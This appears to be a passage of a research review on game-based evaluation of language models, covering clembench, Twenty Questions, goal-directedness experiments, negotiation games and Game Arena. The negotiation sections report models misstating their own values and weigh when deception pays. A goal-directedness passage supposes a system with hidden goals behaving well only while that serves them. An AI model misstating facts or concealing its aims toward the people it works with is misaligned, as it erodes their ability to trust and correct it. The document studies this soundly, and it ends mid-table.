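Vicuna's reply about "the first grid" suggests that these percentages may measure formatting rather than understanding, since a model can understand a game and still forget a tag. Chalamalasetti and colleagues admit that their parser, the program that reads the replies, rejects even slight variations. They prefer this to a parser that would have to interpret what a player meant. Beyer and colleagues add that software that uses a language model as a component often needs output in an exact form, so it is useful to know separately whether a model can provide it. The demand is also reasonable, since these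 researchers completed every episode when they played the games themselves.

This is a good defence of counting format errors, but it does not show that the count measures understanding of the rules. In the 2023 transcripts, the count could understate or overstate understanding. GPT-4 described the grid of Rs correctly but broke the format. In plain Wordle, players could give answers the parser accepted while understanding very little. Most models always opened with "apple", the example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 completed every episode, but Chalamalasetti and colleagues examined 50 of its explanations for its guesses and found that 26 misdescribed the feedback. Only one of the 50 turns combined a correct reading of the feedback with a guess that followed from it.

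Aborting Vicuna's episode was less unfair than it looks, because a more lenient parser would only have turned it into a loss. Vicuna answered "the first grid", but the target was the second, a square outline. Vicuna had also played the describer and had called the outline "Filled as T". Three other open models described it the same way.

The parser caused more problems in the 30-language study. Hakimov and colleagues report that a few combinations of game and language have almost no completed episodes, and they blame the parsing rules. They do not name the combinations, but their results for individual games suggest some likely ones. In the reference game, GPT-5.4 scores 100 in 25 languages, but 40 in Hungarian, 30 in Slovenian, 13 in Romanian, 10 in Lithuanian and 3 in Irish. Claude Opus 4.8 scores at least 93 in all five. The translated rules probably fail to recognise how some models phrase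 their answers, since GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be able to describe a grid in Maltese but not in Romanian, and DeepSeek and Gemma both score 0 in Romanian.

In Irish, GPT-5.4's score of 3 is what it would get by completing and winning just one of its 30 reference games. If it aborted the other 29 and completed everything else, its average percentage played over the 14 games would be 93.1, close to the actual 92.9. If it had won those 29 as well, its Irish clemscore would have been about 91 instead of 84.9, nearly the same as its English score of 91.8. Most of its apparent weakness in Irish therefore probably comes from one faulty game. Checks by native speakers do not reliably prevent this, since Hungarian was one of the six languages they checked.

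Translation faults can also affect completed episodes. In Clean Up, two players work together to move objects to the right places. GPT-5.4 scores 99 or 100 in 28 languages but only 5 in Spanish and Portuguese, although it completed over 99% of its episodes in both. None of the nine models scores above 5 in either language, so the fault almost certainly lies in the game. This undermines Hakimov and colleagues' observation that Serbian scores higher than Spanish on average (55.8 against 54.5) despite having a seventieth as much web text. If the models had done as well at Clean Up in Spanish as they did in Italian, the Spanish average would have been three or four points higher, putting it above Serbian.

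The large differences between models still hold despite this. Apertus completes barely half of its episodes even in English, the language in which the developers wrote the games. But a high-scoring model can lose more points because of the parser than because of its own mistakes, so a gap of a few points in one language may have nothing to do with the model.

A direct test of the effect of parsing would have the same models play the same instances under a strict and a lenient parser. The closest to this is the 2024 rerun of clembench, which corrected the parsing rules. The 19 models in both runs ranked fairly similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 (-1 means reversed rankings and 1 means identical ones). However, the rerun also used new scoring rules and instances, so it cannot isolate the effect of parsing.

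A language model could also take over the judging. *DIALEVAL* (Basta and Kaafar, 2026) uses one model to split an instruction into separate requirements and judge each by a standard suited to its type. Small variations in format are acceptable if the reply still serves its purpose, but numbers must match exactly. By these standards Vicuna's reply would probably pass and "crinkl" would fail. On 200 replies that people had also graded, the system's scores differed from the human ones by 9.6 points on average, compared with 13.1 for an earlier model-based grader. That is respectable for grading finished replies, but a game master has a harder task because it must also extract the move and pass it on, and one misreading can change the rest of the episode.

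### Compared with IFEval and its successors

The best-known static test of instruction following is IFEval, from 2023. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes it as having about 500 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as using the word "delicious" at least three times. The instructions fall into 25 types. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) follows the standard procedure of reporting results under both a strict and a loose check. Reporting both would also improve clembench.

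IFEval scores only whether a reply obeys the instructions. A good restaurant review and a bad one get the same score if both contain "delicious" three times, as instructed. Games measure obedience and task success separately, as do some newer static tests. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses MathIF, which attaches such instructions to mathematics problems and also checks the answers.

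The best models now score close to 100% on IFEval, and researchers have moved on to harder, multi-turn tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three checkable constraints over a conversation with four to ten user turns, and the final reply must satisfy all of them. It includes only tasks that a strong model completed at least once in eight attempts. Even so, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%. Most models passed about a third as many tasks with three constraints as with one. Conversation length made no detectable difference.

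In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), average accuracy with a single constraint fell by 26% between the first turn and the last, and by 63% when users added further constraints along the way. This is compatible with the result from Xu and colleagues. Fifty turns is far more than ten, and Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier assistant turns in advance with a strong model, so the model under test never had to continue from its own mistakes. Canaverde and colleagues also used a language model to judge responses, while Xu and colleagues used programs for the tasks described here. Most clembench games are much shorter than 50 turns, so they provide little evidence about this slow decline.

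In both tests, the model's replies have little or no influence on what the user asks next. The same is true of *StateWise* (2026), which uses scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which the user adds, changes and withdraws constraints. In a game of Taboo, by contrast, a vague clue leads to a wrong guess, and the describer then needs a new clue that still avoids every forbidden word. Schlangen and colleagues argue that games test some abilities more systematically than IFEval does, such as describing something without using certain words or combining several clues.

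Most of the static tests also lack Taboo's conflict between the rules and the goal. It is easy, for example, to write "delicious" three times in a restaurant review. A model facing such a conflict may plausibly break rules that it would otherwise keep, but the clembench results do not establish this. To test it, researchers would have to give a model the same target and forbidden words in a plain request for a definition, with no partner and nothing to win, and count how often it uses a forbidden word. In 2023, GPT-4 completed all of its reference games but only 95% of its Taboo episodes. This is consistent with the idea, but the two games differ in too many other ways to show that the conflict caused the gap.

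The games are now an easier test of instruction following alone than the scripted tests are. GPT-5.4 completes 98.1% of its episodes in English, while no model that Xu and colleagues tested passes half of their checkable tasks. A typical game has a few fixed rules, given in the opening prompt, and a capable model has little trouble following them. For such a model, the percentage played mainly shows that its quality score covers nearly all of its episodes.

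## What cooperative games show about pursuing a goal

A model can complete every episode of a game and still play badly. A Wordle player who repeats a failed guess breaks no rule but wastes an attempt, as does a Taboo guesser who tries "eyesore" twice. Chalamalasetti and colleagues leave strategy out of the prompts, so a player has to work out from the goal that repeating a guess is pointless.

Horst and colleagues write that a good move in a dialogue game takes account of what has already happened and of what should happen next. In Taboo, a player giving a second clue has to consider how the first one failed and prompt a better guess. They contrast this with a mathematics word problem, which already contains all the information a solver needs. A player trying to guess a five-letter word has to make a guess and use the feedback to choose the next one, because reasoning alone can't identify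 the word.

In a cooperative game the players share a goal and have no opponent, so a low quality score means that the players themselves fell short of the goal.

### Wordle: using feedback

Suppose that the target is "apple" and the first guess is "alone". The player learns that A and E are in the right places, that L belongs elsewhere in the word, and that O and N do not occur. A next guess that is consistent with this feedback must meet three conditions:

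- It starts with A and ends with E.
- It has an L in third or fourth place, since L is not the second letter.
- It contains no O and no N.

"Alive" fails because its L is in second place, and "angle" fails because of its N. The common words that pass include "apple", "ample", "amble", "addle", "agile" and "aisle". If the player tries "ample" next, the feedback will show a P in third place and no M, and "apple" is the only word on this list that fits.

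In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues gave GPT-4 a quality score of 3.67 in plain Wordle, and no other model scored above 1.25. The mean and standard deviation they report for GPT-4's 30 episodes are only possible if it won five, two on the fourth guess and three on the fifth. The researchers concluded that none of the models could combine feedback from several turns to narrow down their guesses.

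With a verbal clue, GPT-4's quality score jumped to 49.67, about what a player would get by solving every puzzle on the second guess. But a clue also lets the player find the word through its meaning. The higher score shows that GPT-4 could get from a short definition to a word, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 could use the letters. In the episode with the clue "display", GPT-4 concluded after guessing "panel" that the word ended in "el", and then tried "level", which fits the ending but has nothing to do with displays.

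Chalamalasetti and colleagues write that GPT-4 did better still when a critic, a second copy of GPT-4, commented on each guess first, scoring 50.11 against 47.89. But their results table gives different figures, with GPT-4 scoring slightly worse with the critic (49.11 against 49.67). Both differences are too small to mean much with 30 episodes per version and scores that vary this widely between episodes. In the "display" episode, the critic only agreed that "panel" was a suitable word.

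### Twenty Questions: choosing what to ask

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The game is useful for research because one can calculate how good a question is before hearing the answer. If N candidates are equally likely, the questioner's uncertainty is log₂N bits. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty on average. If the answer would be "yes" for y of the candidates and "no" for the other n,

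expected information gain = log₂N − (y/N × log₂y + n/N × log₂n)

and a group with no candidates in it adds nothing to the sum.

With four weapons and four fruits as candidates, the uncertainty is log₂8 = 3 bits. "Is it a weapon?" leaves four candidates whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can gain. "Is it the watermelon?" will probably leave seven candidates, and its expected gain is 3 − 7/8 × log₂7, or about 0.54 bits. "Is it a physical object?" gains nothing, because the answer is always "yes".

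A player who halves the candidates each time gets from eight to four to two, then names one of the two and is right half the time. This takes three or four questions, 3.5 on average. Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s Information Seeking Strategy*, compared this ideal with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in 90 games with eight candidates each. They built every set so that a halving question always existed, and they kept only games in which ChatGPT found the target. It needed 7.24 questions on average. Simply naming the candidates one after another would have taken about four. (Bertolazzi and colleagues give exactly 4. If one counts the final correct guess, as they do for the ideal player, the average is 4.5.)

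ChatGPT's first question was nearly as informative as the ideal one, and about three quarters of its questions were about a property rather than a single candidate, which is how adults play. But its later questions gained less information than naming candidates one at a time would have. In the eight-candidate games, 39% of its second questions gained no information. In 51 of the 90 games, it kept asking questions when only one candidate remained, which psychologists have also observed in preschool children. In 11 games, it kept asking even after the other player, also ChatGPT, had accidentally revealed the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues take this last failure as a sign that the model was following the form of the game without understanding its purpose.

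These counts are approximate because ChatGPT also judged which candidates each answer ruled out. It was right about 83% of the time in a sample the team checked, so some questions they classed as unnecessary may have been useful.

Two further tests help to explain the poor play. Bertolazzi and colleagues built some of the sets from properties that ChatGPT had listed for the objects, and it did no better, so lack of knowledge was probably not the problem. When they told ChatGPT to list the remaining candidates before each question, the average fell to 6.4 questions, still far above 3.5, and the share of questions about candidates it had already ruled out fell from 13.5% to 8.4%. Part of the problem was therefore that ChatGPT did not keep track of the candidates well.

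*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar benefit in ten-round games about 15 animals. Models found the right animal sooner when they reasoned explicitly about the possible answers than when they generated questions directly. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) proposes using expected information gain as a training signal.

The number of questions in a game is a crude measure, because every lost game has the maximum number. *GuessingGame* (2025) therefore estimates the information gain of each question, in a version that allows open questions about any object. When the gain per question was one standard deviation higher, the expected game length was 43% shorter using one estimate of the gain and 19% shorter using another. A strategy can also do well on average but fail badly on certain targets. *GoT* (2026) tests for this with an adversarial version of the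 game that measures questioners' worst-case performance.

Recent models have nearly the opposite weakness to ChatGPT's. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 5,251 problems with missing information, in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They measure how much information is missing by the number of facts one needs, in the worst case, to be certain of the answer. For example, suppose an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and one can ask whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. Knowing that it has gills is enough to identify the shark, but in the worst case, the turtle, one needs all three facts.

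The models usually detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often answered before they had enough information, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. Huang and colleagues also found that the models solved the logic problems correctly when given the missing facts at the start, so their failures came from how they gathered information.

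ChatGPT in 2023 often kept asking questions after it had the answer, while these newer models often answer before they have enough information. The comparison is loose, since the findings about underestimation come from problems with a fixed list of things to ask about, and Twenty Questions has no such list. In both cases, however, the models misjudge when to stop asking. A score based only on the final answer can miss this, because a model that stops too early may still guess right. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by using several versions of each problem with the same opening information but different answers. They also record separately whether the model had gathered enough information to be certain.

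### Private/Shared: keeping track of what a partner knows

In Private/Shared, the model plays a customer talking to a travel agent, and the game master asks it side questions to test whether it keeps track of what the agent has already heard. For example, when asked whether the agent knows how the customer wants to travel, the model should answer "no" until the customer has mentioned the train, and "yes" from then on. The model sees each side question separately, together with the main conversation so far.

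Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance in these answers, works as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the game master asks 30 side questions, 15 about details the customer has already shared and 15 about details that are still private. A player who always answers "no" is right half the time. Chance agreement is also one half, so kappa is 0. Another player correctly answers "no" to all 15 questions about private details but recognises only nine of the 15 shared ones, so is right 80% of the time. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If this player also answers all the travel agent's questions correctly, the quality score is the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.6, or 75 out of 100.

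Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that when models in 2023 made mistakes as the second player, they nearly always did so by treating shared details as still private. Even so, GPT-4 and Claude did far better in this game than in plain Wordle.

The test is easier than its description suggests. A person in a conversation has to remember what the other person has heard, but a model has the whole conversation in its prompt and can check whether it has mentioned the train. The travel agent also never mishears or forgets, so a high score shows that the model tracks what has been said accurately, but does not show whether it can cope with a partner whose beliefs differ from the record.

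### Drawing and reference games: describing so that a partner can act

The drawing game and the reference game test whether a description is useful to the partner who receives it. In the drawing game, the partner starts with an empty grid and has only the describer's instructions. In the reference game, the partner sees the same three grids as the describer, but perhaps in a different order, so "the first one" may refer to the wrong grid. The describer has to say something that is true only of the target, and the quickest way is often an analogy, such as "looks like a T".

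The games also differ in how they reward partial success. A drawing can still score well after one bad instruction, but an accurate description in the reference game may score nothing if it also fits another grid. In 2023, GPT-4 did better in the drawing episodes it completed than in the reference game, where Claude scored higher.

### The same games in 2026

The 30-language study by Hakimov and colleagues includes later versions of these games. The table gives each game's clemscore in English, and the 2023 column shows scores calculated with the same formula from GPT-4's older results. In GuessWhat, a close relative of Twenty Questions, the player must find a target object by asking yes-or-no questions. In map navigation, the player moves through a map described in text to reach a goal.

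| Game | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Median of seven open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 4 | 64 | 56 | 12 |
| GuessWhat | none | 90 | 94 | 59 |
| Private/Shared | 91 | 97 | 97 | 72 |
| Drawing | 69 | 100 | 45 | 38 |
| Reference game | 75 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Map navigation | none | 91 | 83 | 75 |

The Wordle scores of 4 and 64 are not on the same scale, so the rise between them does not measure improvement reliably. Under the 2023 formula, a player who solved every puzzle on the second guess would score only 50, and nobody can do that reliably without a clue, so either the scoring or the game must have changed. Comparisons within 2026 are safer. Of the 14 games in English, Wordle is GPT-5.4's weakest, and most open-weight models still score very low on it. The two commercial models can clearly use letter feedback, which GPT-4 could barely do.

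The two commercial models no longer have trouble keeping track of shared information or picking out a grid. Even Apertus, the weakest model overall, scores 93 in the English reference game, though only 27 in Private/Shared.

Claude's English score of 45 in the drawing game is misleading, since it scored 95 in German and 98 in Estonian. Five of the nine models scored at least 48 points lower in English than in German, and they can hardly be that much worse at describing grids in English. The most likely explanation is aborted episodes, perhaps caused by some difference between the English prompt and the translated ones.

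In a version of the navigation game about movement within single rooms, both commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, score 100. In another version, which requires reasoning about how the rooms of a whole map connect, GPT-5.4 drops to 65 and Claude to 79, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats GPT-5.4 with 76. Choosing a sensible next step is evidently easier for these models than reasoning about the whole layout.

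None of this shows how much reasoning before answering contributes. Hakimov and colleagues left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting and limited most turns to 500 tokens. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require running the same model on the same instances with reasoning on and off. Bertolazzi and colleagues' test with the list of remaining candidates comes closest, but it used a much older model.

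### Ability and goal-directedness

A model may get a low quality score because it can't do a step that the goal requires, or because it can do the step but doesn't do it. GPT-3.5's Wordle play in 2023 looks like a lack of ability, since it misdescribed the feedback in about half of the explanations the clembench team examined. ChatGPT's Twenty Questions play looks more like a mixture of the two, because it improved when the prompt told it to list the candidates.

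Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the two separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A goal-directedness of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than random choice. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

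The difficulty is finding out what a model could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The procedure has three steps:

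1. The model plays the full task, and the program records the height of its tower.
2. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The program records how far off it is.
3. A simulation adds errors of this size to the true heights, picks the two blocks that then appear tallest and calculates how tall their tower would really be. The average over 10,000 simulations is the result that the model could have achieved.

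In the first of three other tasks, the model was given the blocks' heights and had to work out how to make two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appeared. In the third, it had to do all of this and measure the blocks itself. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

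Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be, and the towers it built were not the best possible. But in a run of the simpler task with four blocks, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest possible tower.

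Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. This measure differs from plain success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, built towers almost perfectly when told what to build, but when they also had to plan them, they did no better than models that were worse at building, so their goal-directedness was lower. The ranking of models was roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about a model.

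Losing track in a longer task cannot be the main reason the models fell short. Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The results were generally better than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers prompted it to "really go for it" and worse when they suggested that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what it could have achieved.

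The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a model that doesn't use its full ability is only weakly pursuing the goal. A model may be able to measure and build but not see how much accuracy the larger task requires, which would be a failure of planning. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always had the right general approach, although some tasks needed an extra hint that a first idea might not be the best one. Training may also have taught models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with taking a dozen measurements. The results are also old now, and the team left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies, so the study cannot show whether the models of late 2026 have the same fault.

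clembench has no comparable measure, but one could build it. For Wordle, a researcher could give a model some feedback and a list of words, and ask which words are consistent with it. If the model gets these right and still makes inconsistent guesses during play, it is not using an ability that it has. Huang and colleagues' logic problems already come close to this design, since the models could draw the right conclusion from the facts but often did not collect them.

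### What play does not show about a model's own goals

In all these experiments, the goal comes from the prompt. A model that describes "ugly" well is pursuing a goal that someone gave it a moment earlier and that lasts only until the episode ends. Everitt and colleagues state that they measure only how models pursue the goal in the prompt, not any goals that a model may have acquired in training.

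Behaviour can also have more than one explanation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI reasoning model, navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time.

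The model may have had a goal of its own, to collect keys. A more ordinary explanation is that it headed for them out of something like habit, because keys usually matter in the games and stories that a model learns from. We can't tell which explanation is right from the moves alone. Arghal and colleagues make the same point about success and failure in general. Repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability, and a system whose goals are quite different from its users' could behave exactly as they want for as long as doing so served its own goals.

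They therefore also trained small classifiers to read information from the model's internal activity. These could recover a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal square, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the moves alone because it connects them to an internal representation of the goal, although the goal itself still came from the prompt.

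Researchers also can't tell from a game transcript whether a model wants to win or is predicting what a keen player would write. On Andreas's account of language models as simulators of agents, the second kind of model should also play well, and the game master would give both the same score. To show that a model has goals of its own, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same goal across many different prompts that don't mention that goal, even when doing so makes it worse at its assigned task. The useless key is a small step towards such a test, but none of the cooperative games in clembench includes one.

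## Games in which the players' interests conflict

Both players get the same score in Taboo and the reference game, so misleading a partner can only hurt them both. When players have different goals, a good move depends on the opponent's goals, and a player can gain by hiding its own. Results also become harder to interpret, since a player may win through its own skill or its opponent's mistakes.

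### Dividing a book, two hats and two balls

In Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in clembench, two players divide a set of items. Each player has a secret value for every kind of item. Each can send up to five messages to the other, and then sends the game master a secret list of the items it wants. If there are enough items for both lists, each player scores the value of its own list. Otherwise both score zero.

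*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one book, two hats and two balls. Player A values the book at 0 points, each hat at 1 and each ball at 4. Player B values the book at 6 and each hat or ball at 1. The whole set is worth 10 points to each player.

An even split gives each player a hat and a ball. The book can't be divided, so it goes to B, who wants it. A then has 5 points and B has 8. But if A swaps its hat for B's ball, A goes up to 8 and B stays at 8. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one player better off without making the other worse off, so the even split is not Pareto-efficient.

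In the cooperative version of the game, the prompt tells both players to maximise their combined score, and the quality score is their total as a percentage of the highest possible total. In the semi-competitive version, each player has to maximise its own score, and the formula is

quality = 100 × (1 − largest gain for one player at no cost to the other / highest score a player could get)

For the even split, the largest such gain is A's 3 points and the highest possible score is 10, so the quality score is 70. The table applies both formulas to four deals. The players in the example reach the third deal.

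| A gets | B gets | A's points | B's points | Pareto-efficient? | Semi-competitive quality | Cooperative quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hat, 1 ball | Book, 1 hat, 1 ball | 5 | 8 | No | 70 | 81 |
| 2 balls | Book, 2 hats | 8 | 8 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| 1 hat, 2 balls | Book, 1 hat | 9 | 7 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | Everything | 0 | 10 | Yes | 100 | 63 |

The last deal gets the maximum score in the semi-competitive version because every item is worth something to B, so A can't gain unless B loses. The score measures whether the players wasted value, but not whether either bargained well for itself. This limitation is hard to avoid in self-play, since one copy of the model can only win what the other loses.

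The example also shows why a player might hide its preferences. A says at the start that it likes balls best and doesn't value the book at all. B could have pretended to want the balls and then "given them up" in return for both hats, which would have earned it 8 points instead of 7. Hakimov and colleagues note that negotiating programs had already learned to do this in 2017, in work by Mike Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the game.

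### Negotiating with and without reasoning

Hakimov and colleagues wanted to know how much models gain from a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before it replies. They tested models in self-play on three games in English, German and Italian:

- Deal or No Deal, with 20 cooperative and 20 semi-competitive instances.
- Clean Up, with 27 instances. Each player sees only its own grid, and the two must agree on where to put the objects so that the grids match.
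- Air Balloon Survival, with 36 instances. The players must agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit. Each has private values for the items. In half of the instances the two sets of values are the same, and in the other half the order of preference is reversed.

The table gives clemscores averaged over the three games and languages.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference |
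|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 61.1 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.5 | 61.4 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 86.6 | 62.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron-9B | 15.2 | 10.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.1 | 35.7 | −20.6 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's gain as 31.4%, but that figure is in points. GPT-5 improved on its starting score by about half, at almost four times the cost. The Qwen and Llama rows are less controlled comparisons than the others because their "on" and "off" versions are separately trained models. The Llama version with reasoning broke the games' rules far more often than the one without, which accounts for much of its drop.

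With reasoning on, GPT-5 gained about 55 points in Deal or No Deal, 24 in Clean Up and 15 in the balloon game. Most of the gain in Deal or No Deal came from avoiding a reporting error rather than from better negotiation. Without reasoning, GPT-5 often agreed on a division and then sent the game master a different one. This ruined 11 of its 20 cooperative games in English and 12 of the semi-competitive ones, compared with one of each when reasoning was on. In a game played in German, GPT-5 mini offered its partner four magnets, and the partner accepted. GPT-5 mini then requested the magnets for itself, and the partner requested every item in the game.

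Conflict between the players mattered surprisingly little. Averaged over all models, quality in Deal or No Deal was 49 in the cooperative version and 46 in the semi-competitive one. The players' interests conflicted in only 38 of the study's 103 instances, so the overall scores mostly reflect whether two copies of a model can find a sensible plan and carry it out. The later 30-language study by Hakimov and colleagues uses the same three games to measure "strategic and social reasoning", although the players in Clean Up have no conflicting interests.

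The balloon game shows the conflict more clearly, because the researchers also report each player's result as a percentage of the best it could have achieved alone. When preferences were opposed, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 90% as the first player and 76% as the second, while Qwen-3 scored 93% and 63%. The rules don't favour the first player, but models in that role tended to repeat their opening proposal until the other player accepted it. Claude 4's scores in the two roles were much closer, at 74% and 72%.

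Reasoning helped GPT-5 adapt to what the other side wanted. In the cooperative games in English, it told its partner its exact values in all 19 games that the researchers could classify. In the semi-competitive games, it never gave its exact values and usually gave only a rough order of preference. Claude 4 didn't share its exact values even in the cooperative games, where sharing them could only have helped, and sometimes said that it didn't want to reveal them. This secrecy looks more like a habit learned from texts about negotiation than a response to the game.

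Outright misstatements were rarer. GPT-5 made none in either version, and Claude 4 without reasoning misstated its values in 5 of 20 semi-competitive games. DeepSeek-v3.1 did so in 6 semi-competitive games and in 9 of 20 cooperative ones, where a false statement hurts both players. It often gave entirely wrong numbers at first and corrected them later. A false statement about one's own interests can therefore result from confusion, which researchers need to rule out before counting the statement as deception.

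The models also differed in the language they reasoned in. When Claude 4 played in German or Italian, 84% of its reasoning was in the language of the game. The open-weight models used the language of the game for only 6% of their reasoning in German and 3% in Italian. Nearly all the rest was in English, even though they mostly addressed their partners in the right language. Checking why such a model made an offer in Italian would therefore require reading English. Hakimov and colleagues describe keeping to one language as a trait of leading commercial models, but Claude was the only one they could examine, because GPT-5's reasoning is hidden. Switching to English may also have affected play. Nemotron with reasoning failed every German game of Deal or No Deal because it made its proposals in English.

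### Games with a known best strategy

A negotiation usually has several efficient deals and no single best one. Some other games have a strategy that provably can't be beaten on average, which gives researchers a fixed standard for judging a player.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. A player who picks each option a third of the time, at random, breaks even on average against anyone. If a player instead picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. No opponent can do better, so 0.25 measures how far this player is from optimal play.

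A player's distance from optimal play measures how much a perfectly informed opponent could win from them, but it is a poor guide to results against ordinary opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays paper is as far from optimal as possible, because scissors beats them every time. Yet they win every round against someone who always plays rock, while the optimal player only breaks even on average against that opponent. The distance also doesn't show why a player falls short. The cause could be poor calculation, a wrong guess about the opponent or a misunderstanding of the goal.

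GTBench (2024) was an early attempt to test language models with games of this general kind. It used ten games, some of which hid information from the players. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and similar studies as showing that even strong models struggled, especially when information was hidden. It also lists several successors from 2025, including PokerBench, which compares models' decisions with optimal ones in 11,000 poker situations.

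Game Arena itself is the largest successor. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run it, and the September 2026 report covers models from February 2026 in chess, poker and Werewolf. Chess and poker involve no conversation, but they show what a fixed standard can add to an evaluation. In chess, the researchers used Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, to estimate each side's chance of winning after every move. The models were about level in the opening, but the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game. The weaker models also began to attempt illegal moves at that point, often more than ten in a game. They had probably memorised standard openings and struggled once the position was new.

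The models played 900,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em poker. Each sequence of cards was dealt twice, with the players' seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The prompt told models to start from optimal play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The main score, the average amount won, measures success against the other models in the pool, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean play closer to optimal. Grok 4 won the third-largest amount but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from taking large sums off weak players.

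Gemini 3 Pro lost money, and its frequent folding helps to explain why. When its opponent raised before the first shared cards appeared, it folded 44% of the time, including with many hands that poker-solving programs would normally play. GPT-5.2, the overall winner, folded 8% of the time.

### Werewolf

Werewolf is a social deduction game, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to work out who they are. Game Arena's version has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. Only the werewolves know which side each player is on. Each night, the doctor picks someone to protect, the seer learns one player's role and the werewolves choose a victim. Each day, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to expel. The village wins if it expels both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

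Suppose the seer has learned that Dana is a werewolf. If the seer announces this, the villagers can expel Dana, but the werewolves now know whom to kill next. Dana can also claim to be the real seer and accuse the other player of lying. The villagers then have to decide whom to believe based on what each player has said and done so far.

How much lying helps a player depends heavily on the rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73% of 500 test games. The seer could announce its role at once and the doctor could protect it every night, so the werewolves could do little. The village's share of wins fell to 57% after Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues barred the doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, ruled that a tied vote would expel nobody, and rotated the speaking order.

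Google announced the first Werewolf results in Kelly (2026), *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. On the leaderboard of January 22, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was first and Gemini 3 Flash second. The same two models lead in the full report from September, which is based on 31,472 games. The table shows the eight models that played all three games. Higher is better in each column. The chess score is an Elo-style rating, and the poker score is the amount won per 100 hands, in units of the larger compulsory bet. The Werewolf rating compares a model's results in each role with those of strong rivals.

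| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 | 0.10 |
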